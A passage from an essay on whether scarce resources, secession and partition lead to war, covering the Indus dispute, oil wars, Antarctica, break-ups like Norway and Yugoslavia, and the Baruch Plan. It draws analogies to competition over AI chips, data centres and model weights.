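Scarcity predicted conflict poorly. Dry basins were about as cooperative as most others, and the amount of water per person made no significant difference. Countries with worse overall relations also had worse relations over water, but this explained only 12 per cent of the variation. Yoffe and colleagues found more trouble where circumstances changed quickly. When the British Empire and the Soviet Union broke up, rivers that one government had managed suddenly ran through several countries, and relations over those rivers were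 much worse than elsewhere. This fits Powell's models of war, in which a sudden change in what each side can take is harder to bargain over than a slow one. Where states had built many dams, the average grade was 4.2 in basins with a treaty and 2.5 in basins without one. The signatories had not been on unusually good terms beforehand, which makes it more likely that the treaties themselves helped.

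### The Indus since 2025

A forecast described in Climate Diplomacy's *Can We Forecast Where Water Conflicts Are Likely to Occur?* lists 44 basins at risk, compared with 29 in earlier work by Yoffe and colleagues. Only six basins, including the Indus, are on both lists. Even in the Indus, the forecasters expected political tension but no armed conflict over water, according to their summary in New Security Beat.

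The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 works more by separation than by sharing. It gives India the three eastern rivers and Pakistan the three western ones, which carry about 80 per cent of the water. India may still build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, within limits on storage. Both countries honoured the treaty through three wars, according to Khaleej Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026).

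On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the next day India placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its alleged support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to cut off its share of the water as an act of war (Latif 2026, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). In May the two nuclear-armed states fought for four days before a ceasefire. The massacre set off that fighting, and India was using the water to put pressure on Pakistan in a dispute about terrorism.

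India has taken little extra water since then. It has stopped sharing river data and attending the joint commission, but Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* explains that India lacks the infrastructure to divert the rivers on a large scale. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) reports that India can use little more of the western rivers without new reservoirs.

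Pakistan went to a court of arbitration in The Hague. On 31 August 2026 the court ruled that the Indus Waters Treaty remains fully in force. It also ordered India to keep parts of the new Ratle dam below certain heights until 90 days after a neutral expert rules on the design, probably in July 2027. India has never recognised this court, according to The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules*, and it rejected the ruling. Khan's *The river in between* (2026) reports that Pakistan also wrote to the UN Security Council, again without success. In November Pakistan's climate minister, who had threatened in June to cut off any hands that blocked his country's water, came to Delhi for a regional conference. India said its position had not changed, according to the Tamil newspaper Dinamalar (2026).

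A government can't take control of a river quickly, because large reservoirs take years to build. Everyone can watch the work, which leaves time for courts and talks. But each new reservoir would make it easier for India to hold back water later, and India has already begun to enlarge the storage at two hydroelectric plants in Kashmir. If India adds much more storage, Pakistan could have to choose between fighting early and accepting worse terms later, like the declining side in the bargaining models.

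### Do states fight for oil?

Oil looks more tempting to seize than a river, because whoever captures the field gets the oil. In *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013) reasoned that an army can seize and hold an oilfield just across the border more easily than one deep inside a country. For pairs of countries with a shared border or nearby coastlines, they compared the distance from each country's closest oil to the other country with the pair's conflicts since the Second World War. When only one country had oil and it lay very near the border, conflict was three to four times as likely as when neither had any. Oil far from the border made no significant difference. When both countries had oil, the risk was higher the more their fields differed in distance from the border.

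The result holds for pairs of countries whose border was in place before anyone discovered the oil, which answers the objection that earlier wars over oil may have decided where the borders run. Caselli and colleagues also allow for lasting differences between countries, so a few belligerent states that happen to have oil near the border can't account for the result. A more serious limitation is that they count disputes well short of war as conflicts. The risk may also still be small even when it is three or four times as high, and a clash near an oilfield isn't necessarily an attempt to capture it.

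The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that oil states are often the aggressors. In *Petro-Aggression*, he defines a petrostate as one whose net oil exports are worth at least a tenth of its economic output. Such states get into militarised disputes at a rate more than 50 per cent higher than other states. According to a Council on Foreign Relations summary of his research, they are also 94 per cent more likely to start wars, although the disputes he counted include threats and displays of force. *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan, 2010) traces the pattern to petrostates with revolutionary governments, such as Libya under Gaddafi. Leaders who have risked their lives to gain power tend to accept risks abroad too, and oil revenue makes them less dependent on anyone at home who might restrain them.

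It is unclear how much of this is due to oil. A review of the book in New Security Beat (2013) notes that revolutionary governments start more conflicts whether or not they have oil. Caselli and colleagues found the reverse of Colgan's pattern among neighbours. Oil-rich countries were relatively unlikely to attack, and even less likely if their own oil was near the border. The researchers suggest that their narrower sample or larger number of controls may explain the difference.

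Researchers also disagree about the effect of oil prices. Hendrix (2017), in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, found that petrostates get into more disputes when prices are high. Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found that they start fewer. By the later estimate, the rate per petrostate falls from about one dispute every 40 years when prices are low to about one every 80 years when prices are high. Disputes are so rare that a few cases or a different choice of controls can reverse a result.

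In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Emily Meierding of the Naval Postgraduate School examines the motives in individual wars over a century and concludes that countries do not launch major wars to acquire oil. An aggressor would have to pay for the invasion and occupation, other states would probably retaliate, and the oil companies whose help it needed might stay away. She writes in Good Authority that the fighters in so-called oil wars had other reasons, such as national pride, and that leaders grabbed oil only when they believed their survival depended on it. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the exception among wars that began this way. Christopher Fettweis (2009) argues more simply that buying oil will always be cheaper than seizing it.

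Meierding's conclusion is compatible with the threefold or fourfold risk near borders, because she accepts that countries have minor confrontations over oil, like the one between China and Vietnam over a drilling rig in 2014, and Caselli and colleagues count disputes of that sort. Oil near a border seems to cause minor disputes that seldom grow into wars of conquest. The studies disagree about which countries start conflicts. In Caselli and colleagues' model, the country without oil has the stronger motive to attack, while Colgan's aggressors already have plenty of oil. Meierding must also judge which motive mattered most in wars that had several, so her count could miss a war that had a stronger motive but would not have happened without oil.

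### Why land is worse

The political scientist John Vasquez argued in 1995 that wars cluster among neighbours because neighbours have territorial disputes. He and Marie Henehan later examined militarised disputes from 1816 to 1992 and found that those over territory were more likely to become wars than those over a government's policies or its right to rule. The water data fit this explanation and suggest that proximity itself is not the main problem. Yoffe and colleagues excluded territorial quarrels, and among the countries left in their sample, those that shared a border cooperated more over water than those that shared only a basin.

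Land often presents two of the obstacles to agreement that bargaining theorists describe. It can strengthen whoever holds it, and people may come to see it as indivisible. A neighbour's army is also usually close enough to make a threat to seize the land believable.

Even so, some territorial disputes end without conquest. Nigeria and Cameroon clashed during the 1990s over the Bakassi peninsula, which lies in oil-rich waters. The International Court of Justice awarded it to Cameroon in 2002, and Nigeria, though much stronger, withdrew its troops in 2006. Vasquez and Henehan's comparison can't show how common such endings are, because data on militarised disputes leave out claims that diplomats settled quietly.

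### Losers who could leave and losers who could not

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970) that the supply of open land determined what happened to the losers of a war. He compared two regions of South America. In the Amazon basin, villages typically stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart in forest that was nearly all fit for farming. They fought often, for revenge, women or prestige, but rarely for land. The winners had no way to stop a beaten village from clearing a new patch of forest and living about as well as before, so the villages scattered and stayed independent.

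The short valleys of coastal Peru have desert on both sides, mountains behind and the sea in front. Once farmers had filled a valley, they fought over land, and the losers had nowhere to go. If the winners let them stay, the losers had to pay tribute or submit to the winners' rule. Carneiro believed that villages combined in this way into chiefdoms, then kingdoms, and finally an empire. He called the theory circumscription because barriers enclosed the land.

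In this account, the open forest prevented conquest but not violence, since villages usually fled after a defeat or to avoid the next attack. Conquest in Peru did not always require a battle. The Incas made a policy of trying persuasion before force, and Carneiro thinks many small states gave up their independence under threat. The closest thing to peaceful separation was when growing villages split. Amazonian villages often did so before they reached 100 people, while villages in coastal Peru, where land was short, may have averaged more than 300.

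Carneiro knew of exceptions and extended the theory to cover them. Chiefdoms had arisen along the Amazon even though open forest lay behind them. He explained that the river's floods made its banks far more fertile than the forest, so defeated groups would rather submit than leave. Among the Yanomamo, villages at the centre of the territory fought more than those at the edge, and he accepted Napoleon Chagnon's explanation that neighbours on every side can enclose a village as effectively as a desert. These additions are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute, because almost any place where a state arose can count as enclosed. Carneiro admits that his reconstruction of events in Peru rests on inference.

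Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, object that the theory assumes every community dreamt of conquering its neighbours. If many did not, an enclosed valley could hold independent villages for a long time. Testart (2012), in *Comment on R. L. Carneiro's Article on the Origin of the State*, complains that the theory does not define a state. Winning a war and collecting tribute does not by itself give a ruler a monopoly on legitimate violence, which Max Weber thought essential to a state. Testart's objection does less damage to the narrower claim relevant here, that losers keep their independence more easily when they can move somewhere nearly as good.

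### Antarctica

By the 1940s Antarctica was the only continent that still had unclaimed land, and seven states had claimed parts of it. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that had landed to rebuild a base. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to. In 1959 these nine countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, together with Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

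The signatories could agree to the Antarctic Treaty because it leaves ownership open. Under Article IV, no signatory gives up its claim or recognises anyone else's, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. A country therefore has no legal reason to drive out a rival's expedition. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and the states that take part in its decisions may inspect one another's stations at any time. This gave the Americans and the Soviets some assurance that neither would secretly arm the continent. Decisions require consensus, so a majority can't overrule a claimant.

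Restraint was also easy for the twelve countries. Their scientists had just worked together in the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, keeping troops in Antarctica would have been expensive, and nobody could mine there at a profit. The signatories left minerals out of the treaty and banned mining in a separate protocol in 1991. Shared control has lasted for more than sixty years, but no one has yet found anything in Antarctica valuable enough to test it.

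### Are chips, data centres and model weights like these resources?

Peace was easier to keep where a rival could buy the resource, as with oil, or where the parties could divide it finely. India and Bangladesh, for example, have a treaty that splits the dry-season flow of the Ganges in ten-day periods, with half going to each when the river is low (Deb, *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry*). But the treaty expires on 12 December 2026, and the two governments have announced no successor. Peace was also easier to keep where the resource was dispersed, so that losers could find more of it elsewhere, and where seizing it brought little gain. No study has tested these four features together, so they are a rough guide at best.

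The main physical and digital inputs to advanced AI are specialised chips, the data centres that house them, and model weights, which are the numbers a system learns in training and needs to run.

| Input | Tradable? | Divisible? | Dispersed? | Low gain from seizure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, unless governments restrict exports | Yes, by the unit | The chips are, but the most advanced factories are not | Low for a factory, higher for finished chips |
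| Data centres | Yes, since owners can rent out computing time | Yes, by the machine or the hour | Partly | Fairly low, because the site needs power, staff and spare parts |
| Model weights | Yes, though developers may refuse to sell their best | Copies are easy to make, but an exclusive lead is not divisible | As widely as the copies | No, because a thief gets the whole model |

Buying chips, like buying oil, is usually much cheaper than fighting for them. Export controls weaken this reason for peace by taking away the option to buy. Most of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. An invader who captured the factories there intact would still need foreign machines, materials and engineers to run them, so Meierding's reasons for not seizing oilfields apply even more strongly. But a government may also attack a factory or a data centre to deny it to a rival, which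 doesn't require holding the site or keeping it working. The oil studies are mostly about capture, so they give little reason to think that sabotage or bombing is unlikely.

Model weights are the least like oil or land, because a thief can copy them without an army and leave the owner's copy intact. The owner can still use the system but loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. A small state or criminal group could in principle steal the weights, although it would still need enough chips to run the model.

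## Secession and partition: how often groups part without war, and whether peace lasts

Carneiro's Amazonian villagers could walk away from a quarrel because they had open forest to move into. People who want to leave a modern state usually have nowhere else to go, so they try to secede, which means withdrawing their region from the state to form a new one. The state has strong reasons to resist, because it would lose territory, people and tax revenue, and its new neighbour might be hostile.

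### How often claims turn violent

Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, made an unusually broad count, looking for every organised movement between 1945 and 2012 that demanded more self-rule for an ethnic or regional group, excluding colonies. Some wanted independence, as Scottish nationalists do. Others wanted much less, such as the Jurassians, who campaigned for their own canton within Switzerland. Of the 464 movements, 150 (32 per cent) turned violent at some point, but only a small minority were violent in any one year.

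Few of the peaceful movements won independence. Seventy per cent of all the movements were still pressing their claims in 2012, and the average movement had been active for 30 years. Sambanis and colleagues also recorded how governments responded to a random sample of 106 movements. Of the 303 concessions they found, 242 extended autonomy, 51 granted cultural rights such as the use of a language, and only 10 granted independence. Separatist groups therefore usually stay in the state without going to war, and keep bargaining with the government over how much they may run for themselves.

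Researchers who begin with more serious conflicts find much more violence. Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, compared their data with two other datasets. In CONIAS, from Heidelberg University, 80 per cent of 182 separatist conflicts turned violent. In a widely used dataset by the political scientist Kathleen Cunningham, 52 per cent of 156 did. These shares are higher mostly because the other researchers left out peaceful movements that Germann and Sambanis included. The CONIAS coders, for example, start the Northern Ireland conflict in 1968, a year before the civil war there, although nationalists had been contesting elections for decades. They start the Corsican conflict in 1975, the year a terrorist campaign began.

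How quickly violence seems to arrive also depends on the starting point. Sambanis and colleagues count from a group's first organised claim to self-rule and find that violence, when it occurred, began six and a half years later on average. Toft (2012), in *Self-Determination, Secession, and Civil War*, cites a study that put the average time from peaceful protest to rebellion at about 13 years. But the news site InsideSources, summarising a dataset by the political scientist Bridget Coggins, reports that 87 per cent of the movements that turned violent did so within two years. Coggins's cases are demands for full independence, while fewer than a third of the movements in the random sample began with one. A group may spend years asking for autonomy without bloodshed and then face a much higher risk of violence once it demands independence.

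### How often secessionists win a state

In a draft of *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, Ryan Griffiths and Louis Wasser list 315 independence movements between 1900 and 2006 and record whether each was violent and whether it succeeded. To qualify, a movement had to have a flag and at least 100 people, claim at least 100 square kilometres, declare independence and last a week. They counted a movement as violent if fighting killed at least 25 people, and as successful if it won full independence within a year of its peak.

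| Type of territory | Movements | Violent | Won independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas colonies with a legal right to leave from 1960 | 58 | 9% | 100% |
| Other overseas territories | 54 | 24% | 41% |
| Regions contiguous with the rest of the state | 203 | 55% | 17% |
| All | 315 | 41% | 37% |

Decolonisation accounts for half of the successes. In 1960 the United Nations declared that overseas colonies had a right to independence, and every movement in such a colony then won it, nearly always without much fighting. Including colonies, 28 per cent of movements separated peacefully, compared with only 10 per cent (20 out of 203) of those in contiguous regions.

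Fourteen of those 20 left the Soviet Union as it collapsed in 1991. The other six were Norway in 1905, Finland in 1917, Syria in 1961 (from a union with Egypt), Macedonia in 1991, Slovakia in 1993 and Montenegro in 2006. Including Finland is generous, since it fell into civil war within two months of declaring independence.

Coggins's figures on success are harder to use because they conflict. According to InsideSources, her dataset contains 259 movements from 1931 to 2000, of which 56 (22 per cent) had some success and about two-thirds never involved armed conflict. But Coggins (2017), in *How Do States Respond to Secession?*, writes that about two-thirds of those who demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually won it, usually with some violence. Her two-thirds can hardly describe all 259 movements, because that would mean about 170 new states, and the United Nations gained only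 140 members between 1945 and 2002, some of them old countries that joined late. The figure of 56 also looks low for a dataset that includes colonies, because more than a hundred countries became independent in those years, though some did not have to campaign for it. Griffiths and Wasser's 37 per cent lies between the two and is easier to interpret, because they show how much of it comes from colonies.

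Democracy makes violence less common, but it does not seem to make separation easier. Among the contiguous regions, Griffiths and Wasser found violence in 42 per cent of movements in democracies and 61 per cent of those elsewhere, excluding four movements in states with only two units. Only two of the 59 movements in democracies won a state, Ireland by force and Montenegro by a vote. Coggins counts only about a dozen countries, out of some 194, whose laws give any region a possible way to secede. The United States is not one of them, and Griffiths finds in *The Disunited States* (2025) that Americans who advocate secession are generally unaware of the difficulties.

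Griffiths and Wasser (2019) find no evidence that violence helps a movement win independence. They also find that no contiguous region has become a state without using institutional methods, alone or alongside protest or force. Other scholars have concluded that violence helps, and the Global Observatory drew on research of this kind when it warned that violent secessionists are the ones who tend to gain statehood. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, for example, found that only four of 45 secession campaigns succeeded, all of them violent. But they studied protest and rebellion, so they left out movements that worked mainly through elections and parliaments. With those included, 22 per cent of the peaceful movements in contiguous regions succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of the violent ones.

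That does not prove that staying peaceful improves a group's chances, because peaceful movements often face governments that were already more willing to let them go. In *Secessionism*, Coggins (2014) found that no movement succeeded where the government used violence and the secessionists did not. Some disputes stay fairly quiet because one side has crushed the other.

### Why some governments let a region go

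According to Griffiths (2017), a government's consent almost guarantees independence for a group that wants to secede, since other countries have little reason to object to a settlement that the parties have already made.

The political scientist Ahsan Butt argues that whether a government gives this consent depends on how much it fears a future war. Secession shifts power suddenly. The parent state loses land and people, the new state acquires an army, and any hostile country nearby becomes relatively stronger. A government that expects to fight the new state or an old rival therefore faces the commitment problem of the bargaining models and has reason to use force early. If it expects peace, it can negotiate. In Butt's theory, its expectations depend on how hostile the two groups have been and how dangerous the region is.

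Butt expects a fearful government to use more force when the secessionists have more foreign support. He expects something like policing if they have little support, a military campaign if they have a moderate amount, and repression of the whole group if they have a great deal.

Barbara Walter, another political scientist, thinks governments fight separatists mainly to discourage other groups from making the same demand. A state with many minorities would then be less willing to let one go, even one that posed no danger. In 2006 she tested this by scoring governments' responses to separatist movements from 0 (no concession) to 3 (independence). Countries with more ethnic groups conceded less.

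Walter's list had left out many peaceful movements, and she had underestimated how often governments made concessions. Sambanis and colleagues repeated her analysis with a longer list and corrected records. Her estimate of the effect of each additional ethnic group on concessions was −0.10, which was statistically significant. In their two versions it shrank to −0.04 and −0.01, and neither was significant. Erika Forsberg's 2013 study of territorial concessions from 1989 to 2004 found no sign that they set off further separatist conflicts. The smaller estimates don't rule out that some governments fear a chain of secessions, because the number of ethnic groups is only a rough measure of how many are likely to want to leave.

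*Peaceful and Violent Separatism in North America, Europe, and the Middle East* (Butt 2017) uses Israel's response to the first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, to test Butt's theory against Walter's. No other group in Israel was likely to demand a state after the Palestinians, so Walter's theory predicts concessions. Israel instead used force and refused to accept a fully sovereign Palestinian state. Butt attributes this to Israel's past wars with its Arab neighbours and to a tendency among Israelis to see Palestinian nationalism as part of wider Arab hostility. He concedes that his theory explains less about recent decades, when religious settlers gained political influence. It also does not explain why Israel used more military force in the second uprising, when the Palestinians had little material help from abroad.

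A further difficulty with Butt's theory is that a government that wants to keep a region for its oil or out of national pride can always say it is worried about security. The theory is more convincing where the danger was visible before the dispute began, as it was in Israel.

In *Between Dissolution and Blood* (2015), Griffiths argues that regions with a unique administrative status have a better chance of leaving peacefully, because the government can let them go without setting a precedent for the rest. In 1991, for instance, Moscow accepted the departure of the Soviet Union's other republics but refused to release Chechnya, which was a unit within the Russian republic. The difference in status had little to do with how strongly the Chechens wanted to leave, but it let Moscow limit which territories could go.

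### Four break-ups compared

Norway and Czechoslovakia are the standard examples of peaceful separation, while Yugoslavia and the United States show how badly an attempt can go.

| | Norway and Sweden, 1905 | Czechoslovakia, 1993 | Yugoslavia, 1991–95 | United States, 1861–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior borders | Two kingdoms with one king | Two republics in a federation | Six republics in a federation | Individual states in a federation |
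| Mixed population | Very little | Few Czechs in Slovakia or Slovaks in the Czech lands | Large Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia, few Serbs in Slovenia | Many Unionists and about 3.5 million enslaved people in the seceding states |
| External threat as the parent state saw it | Low | Low after the Cold War | Little from foreign armies, but deep fear between Serbs and Croats | Fear of British and French influence on a divided continent |
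| Who held the army | Each kingdom had its own | The federation, whose army the two sides then divided | The federation, whose army came under Serbian influence, while the republics had their own forces | The federal government, but it was small and both sides raised new armies |
| Consent | Sweden agreed after negotiations | Leaders of both republics agreed | Serbia resisted most of the departures | The federal government refused |
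| Outcome | No war | No war | More than 100,000 dead | At least 620,000 dead |

All four states had internal borders before they broke up, so those borders can't explain why two of the break-ups were peaceful. Prior borders do give the parties an existing line to divide along, and Coggins finds that other countries more readily recognise a new state that keeps an existing internal boundary.

Norway already had its own parliament, government and army when it declared the union with Sweden over in June 1905. The immediate dispute was over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad. The Swedish parliament wanted evidence that Norwegians supported independence, and Norwegians voted for it by 368,208 to 184. But both countries called up troops during the talks that followed, and the agreement required Norway to demolish forts along the border. Butt treats this condition and Scandinavia's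 distance from the main European rivalries as important. Giving up the forts made Norway less threatening to Sweden in a way the Swedes could check.

The Czech leader Václav Klaus and the Slovak leader Vladimír Mečiar negotiated the break-up of Czechoslovakia after elections in June 1992. They held no referendum, and polls suggested that most people in both republics preferred to stay together. The two governments divided most federal property, including military equipment, two to one, roughly in line with population. Butt attributes the peaceful split to the collapse of the Soviet Union, German unification and the lack of past violence between Czechs and Slovaks.

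Walter's theory fits both cases as well as Butt's does. Each state had only two main parts, so neither Stockholm nor Prague had to worry that another region would follow the first out. Griffiths and Wasser found four independence movements in two-part states during the 20th century, in Norway, Slovakia, Syria and Flanders, and all were peaceful. The Flemish movement has not won independence from Belgium, largely because the Flemish disagree about whether they want it.

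The break-up of Yugoslavia allows a closer comparison because several republics left the same federation and faced the same army. In Slovenia, which had few Serbs, the fighting lasted ten days and killed fewer than a hundred people. The army left Macedonia without a fight. The long wars were in Croatia, where Serbs made up about 12 per cent of the population, and Bosnia, where they made up 31 per cent and no group had a majority. The violence was worst where a new border would separate many Serbs from Serbia. If Serbian leaders had mainly wanted to deter further departures, they would have fought much harder for Slovenia, one of the first two republics to declare independence. No foreign army threatened Serbia at first either, although Butt's theory also allows for fear of the new state itself. Croatia's fascist government had murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs during the Second World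 War, and Serb politicians constantly invoked those killings.

Abraham Lincoln made much the same argument about precedent as Walter, warning in his first inaugural address that a minority that seceded would set an example for a minority of its own to secede from it. Butt emphasises the Union's fear of sharing the continent with a rival that European powers could support. In his theory, how much force a government uses usually depends on how much foreign support the secessionists have. That support had not arrived in 1861, but he argues that Lincoln escalated at the battle of Bull Run partly to discourage Britain from providing it.

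Peaceful separation would also have left the dispute over slavery unresolved. The Southern states seceded to protect slavery, and an independent Confederacy would probably have kept quarrelling with the North over the western territories and over enslaved people who escaped across the border. An agreement between the two governments could have prevented the war, but it would have left millions of people in slavery who had no vote on secession.

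Government consent matches the outcome in all four cases, but it explains little by itself, because a government that consents has already decided not to fight. The number of people on the wrong side of the border explains most of the variation within Yugoslavia. Fear of a stronger rival fits the outcomes in Norway, Czechoslovakia and the United States. Four cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most.

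### Does partition keep the peace after a war?

People sometimes propose partition, the division of a state or territory between hostile groups, as a remedy after fighting has begun. Chaim Kaufmann made the best-known case for it in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996).

Kaufmann argued that peace after an ethnic civil war requires each group to have a territory it can defend. In his account, people may have friends and political allies in the other group before a war, but once militias start choosing victims by ethnicity, nobody can safely ignore their own ethnicity. A village surrounded by the other group is hard to defend but could also be a base for attacks, so both sides gain by striking first and driving out the people they fear. A power-sharing government doesn't remove this danger, because it asks people to disarm while they still live within reach of those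 who tried to kill them. Kaufmann therefore thought a new border would do little good unless people also moved, and he wanted outside powers to protect them as they did so. Of 27 ethnic civil wars that had ended since 1944, he found that only eight were settled by an agreement that left the country undivided.

Moving people in this way usually forces many of them from their homes. It can also reward the militias that began the expulsions, and other groups may learn that enough violence will get them a state. Kaufmann answered that outsiders should move people only when the war has already made living together impossible.

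Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder supported partition on different grounds in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007). They found that peace lasted more often after nationalist civil wars when the two sides became separate sovereign states than when they shared a state, with or without regional autonomy. They reasoned that independent governments make fewer decisions together and so have fewer occasions to fight. Carter Johnson's *Partitioning to Peace* (2008) came closer to Kaufmann's view. He found that war did not return for at least five years where partition had separated the groups completely, while incomplete separations did no better than undivided states.

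Nicholas Sambanis reached the opposite conclusion in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000). He examined about 125 civil wars, of which 21 had led to partition, and found that partition did not significantly reduce the risk of another war. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), he and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl used new data and again found that partition had no general advantage over keeping the country together.

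The studies disagree partly because they cover different wars. Chapman and Roeder studied only nationalist conflicts, whereas Sambanis's earlier study also included wars over who should control the central government, in which partition is seldom an option. Partition is also more likely after some kinds of war than others. Rebels may get a state because they have won on the battlefield, or because a foreign army is holding the front line. Peace might then last because one side is beaten or the foreign army stays, and researchers might wrongly credit the new border. They could also underestimate partition's effect on peace if countries divide only after the worst wars, when peace would be fragile under any arrangement.

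Researchers must also decide what counts as a partition. Bangladesh and Eritrea became recognised states, but Cyprus has been divided since 1974 by a line that most countries do not accept as a border. There has been little fighting across it, so including Cyprus makes partition look more successful. Because there are so few partitions, each decision matters. If war returned after two of 20 partitions, the failure rate would be 10 per cent, and reclassifying three successes as failures would raise it to 25 per cent.

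Whether a separation is counted as a lasting peace can depend on how long researchers follow it. Eritrea left Ethiopia in 1993 with the Ethiopian government's consent, and the two countries were on good terms for several years. In 1998 they began a border war that killed tens of thousands of people. A researcher who stopped counting after four years would record a lasting peace. One who followed the case for longer but counted only new civil wars might do the same, because this war was between two states.

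India and Pakistan show how much that last choice can leave out. Britain divided its Indian empire in 1947, amid massacres that killed between several hundred thousand and two million people. About 15 million people fled or moved across the new borders. Within months the two countries were at war over Kashmir, and they fought again in 1965, 1971 and 1999. Kaufmann could point out that partition left ownership of Kashmir unsettled, and his critics could reply that it gave the two sides national armies to fight over it. In 1971 Pakistan itself broke apart in a war of secession that created Bangladesh. Nobody knows how many people would have died if India had stayed whole, so even this case does not settle the argument.

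In Sudan, separation came after autonomy had failed. The agreement that ended the first civil war in 1972 gave the largely non-Arab south more self-government. As Toft recounts, the north later cancelled it and insisted that the south follow Islamic law, and the war resumed. Southerners had good reason to distrust another promise of autonomy. The next settlement gave them a referendum on independence, and 99 per cent voted to leave. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and fought Sudan over the Heglig oilfield the following year. South Sudan's leaders went to war with each other at the end of 2013.

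*Secession and Survival* (Siroky, 2009) also concludes that secession rarely ends ethnic conflict and does not ensure the safety of the minorities who remain. Some new states face secessions of their own, and others get into disputes with the state they left.

### Separation without a border

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a contest over advanced AI would end in peaceful separation. They come mostly from cases in which governments were defending land, which can't be copied as software can. A founder who leaves an AI company to start another does not need the old company to give up territory, and the split leaves no minority on the wrong side of a new border.

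A border limits what former partners can do to each other, because soldiers have to cross it and the other side can often see them gathering. Kaufmann's remedy depends on this, since people feel safer when their enemies are farther away and they hold ground they can defend. But someone can use an AI system in one country to attack computers in another, and the harm from a serious accident could also cross borders.

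Butt's argument applies more readily, since it depends on what the departing side might do later. A government that expected to become much weaker because of another country's AI would have the same reason to use force as a state that fears a hostile new neighbour. Norway eased a similar fear by demolishing forts where the Swedes could see it. AI developers would need to accept limits that outsiders could check as easily, which would be difficult because software is much easier to hide than a fort.

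It is also harder to say whose consent would be enough for AI powers to separate. When a region secedes, the parent state's agreement is usually enough. According to Coggins, the agreement of the strongest countries can be enough when the parent state objects. Two AI powers could agree to separate, but people in every other country would still be exposed to what each of them built.

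## Earlier technologies: nuclear weapons and labour-saving machines

A new technology can change the balance of power within a few years, sometimes before rivals know how far it has developed. In a secession dispute, by contrast, the territory is fixed and the province's government can judge roughly how strong it would be alone. Nuclear weapons are the closest past case of states contesting a transformative technology. Governments have tried to put the bomb under shared control and have attacked one another's programmes, but more often they have let a rival build it.

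### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy development, from uranium mines to the plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb. Governments could run harmless activities, such as medical research, under licence.

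The plan built on a report largely shaped by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who doubted that inspectors could tell a peaceful national programme from a military one. If the authority alone could run enrichment plants, inspectors would not have to make that distinction, because any national plant would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

Baruch added that violators must be punished swiftly and that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards.

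Neither government would go first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs without any way to check that nobody else was building them. Destroying the bombs would not have solved this commitment problem, because American engineers would still have known how to make more.

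The commission approved Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until both sides gave up.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks, and Baruch insisted that no country have a veto over punishment, although no vote could have made a great power submit to it. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, his spies had already obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and he gave no sign that he was willing to stop.

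### Why the United States did not strike first

As the talks failed, the United States was in the position of the declining side in the bargaining models, facing a rival that would soon be much stronger. Some Americans favoured preventive force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in early 1946 that if any country outside US alliances began making atomic weapons, the United States should destroy that country's capacity to make them. President Truman never adopted the idea.

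A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would probably not have worked. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and it did not know where the main Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning Western Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that even the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender. The models predict a preventive attack only if victory stops the rival's rise, and American planners could not guarantee that.

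They also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Many officials objected on moral grounds as well. A year after the test, the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week. Since all these reasons favoured restraint, the episode doesn't show which would have been enough alone.

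The military obstacles were smaller with China, which had no bomb in 1963 and could not strike the United States. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy's officials considered options including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate an American attack on it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

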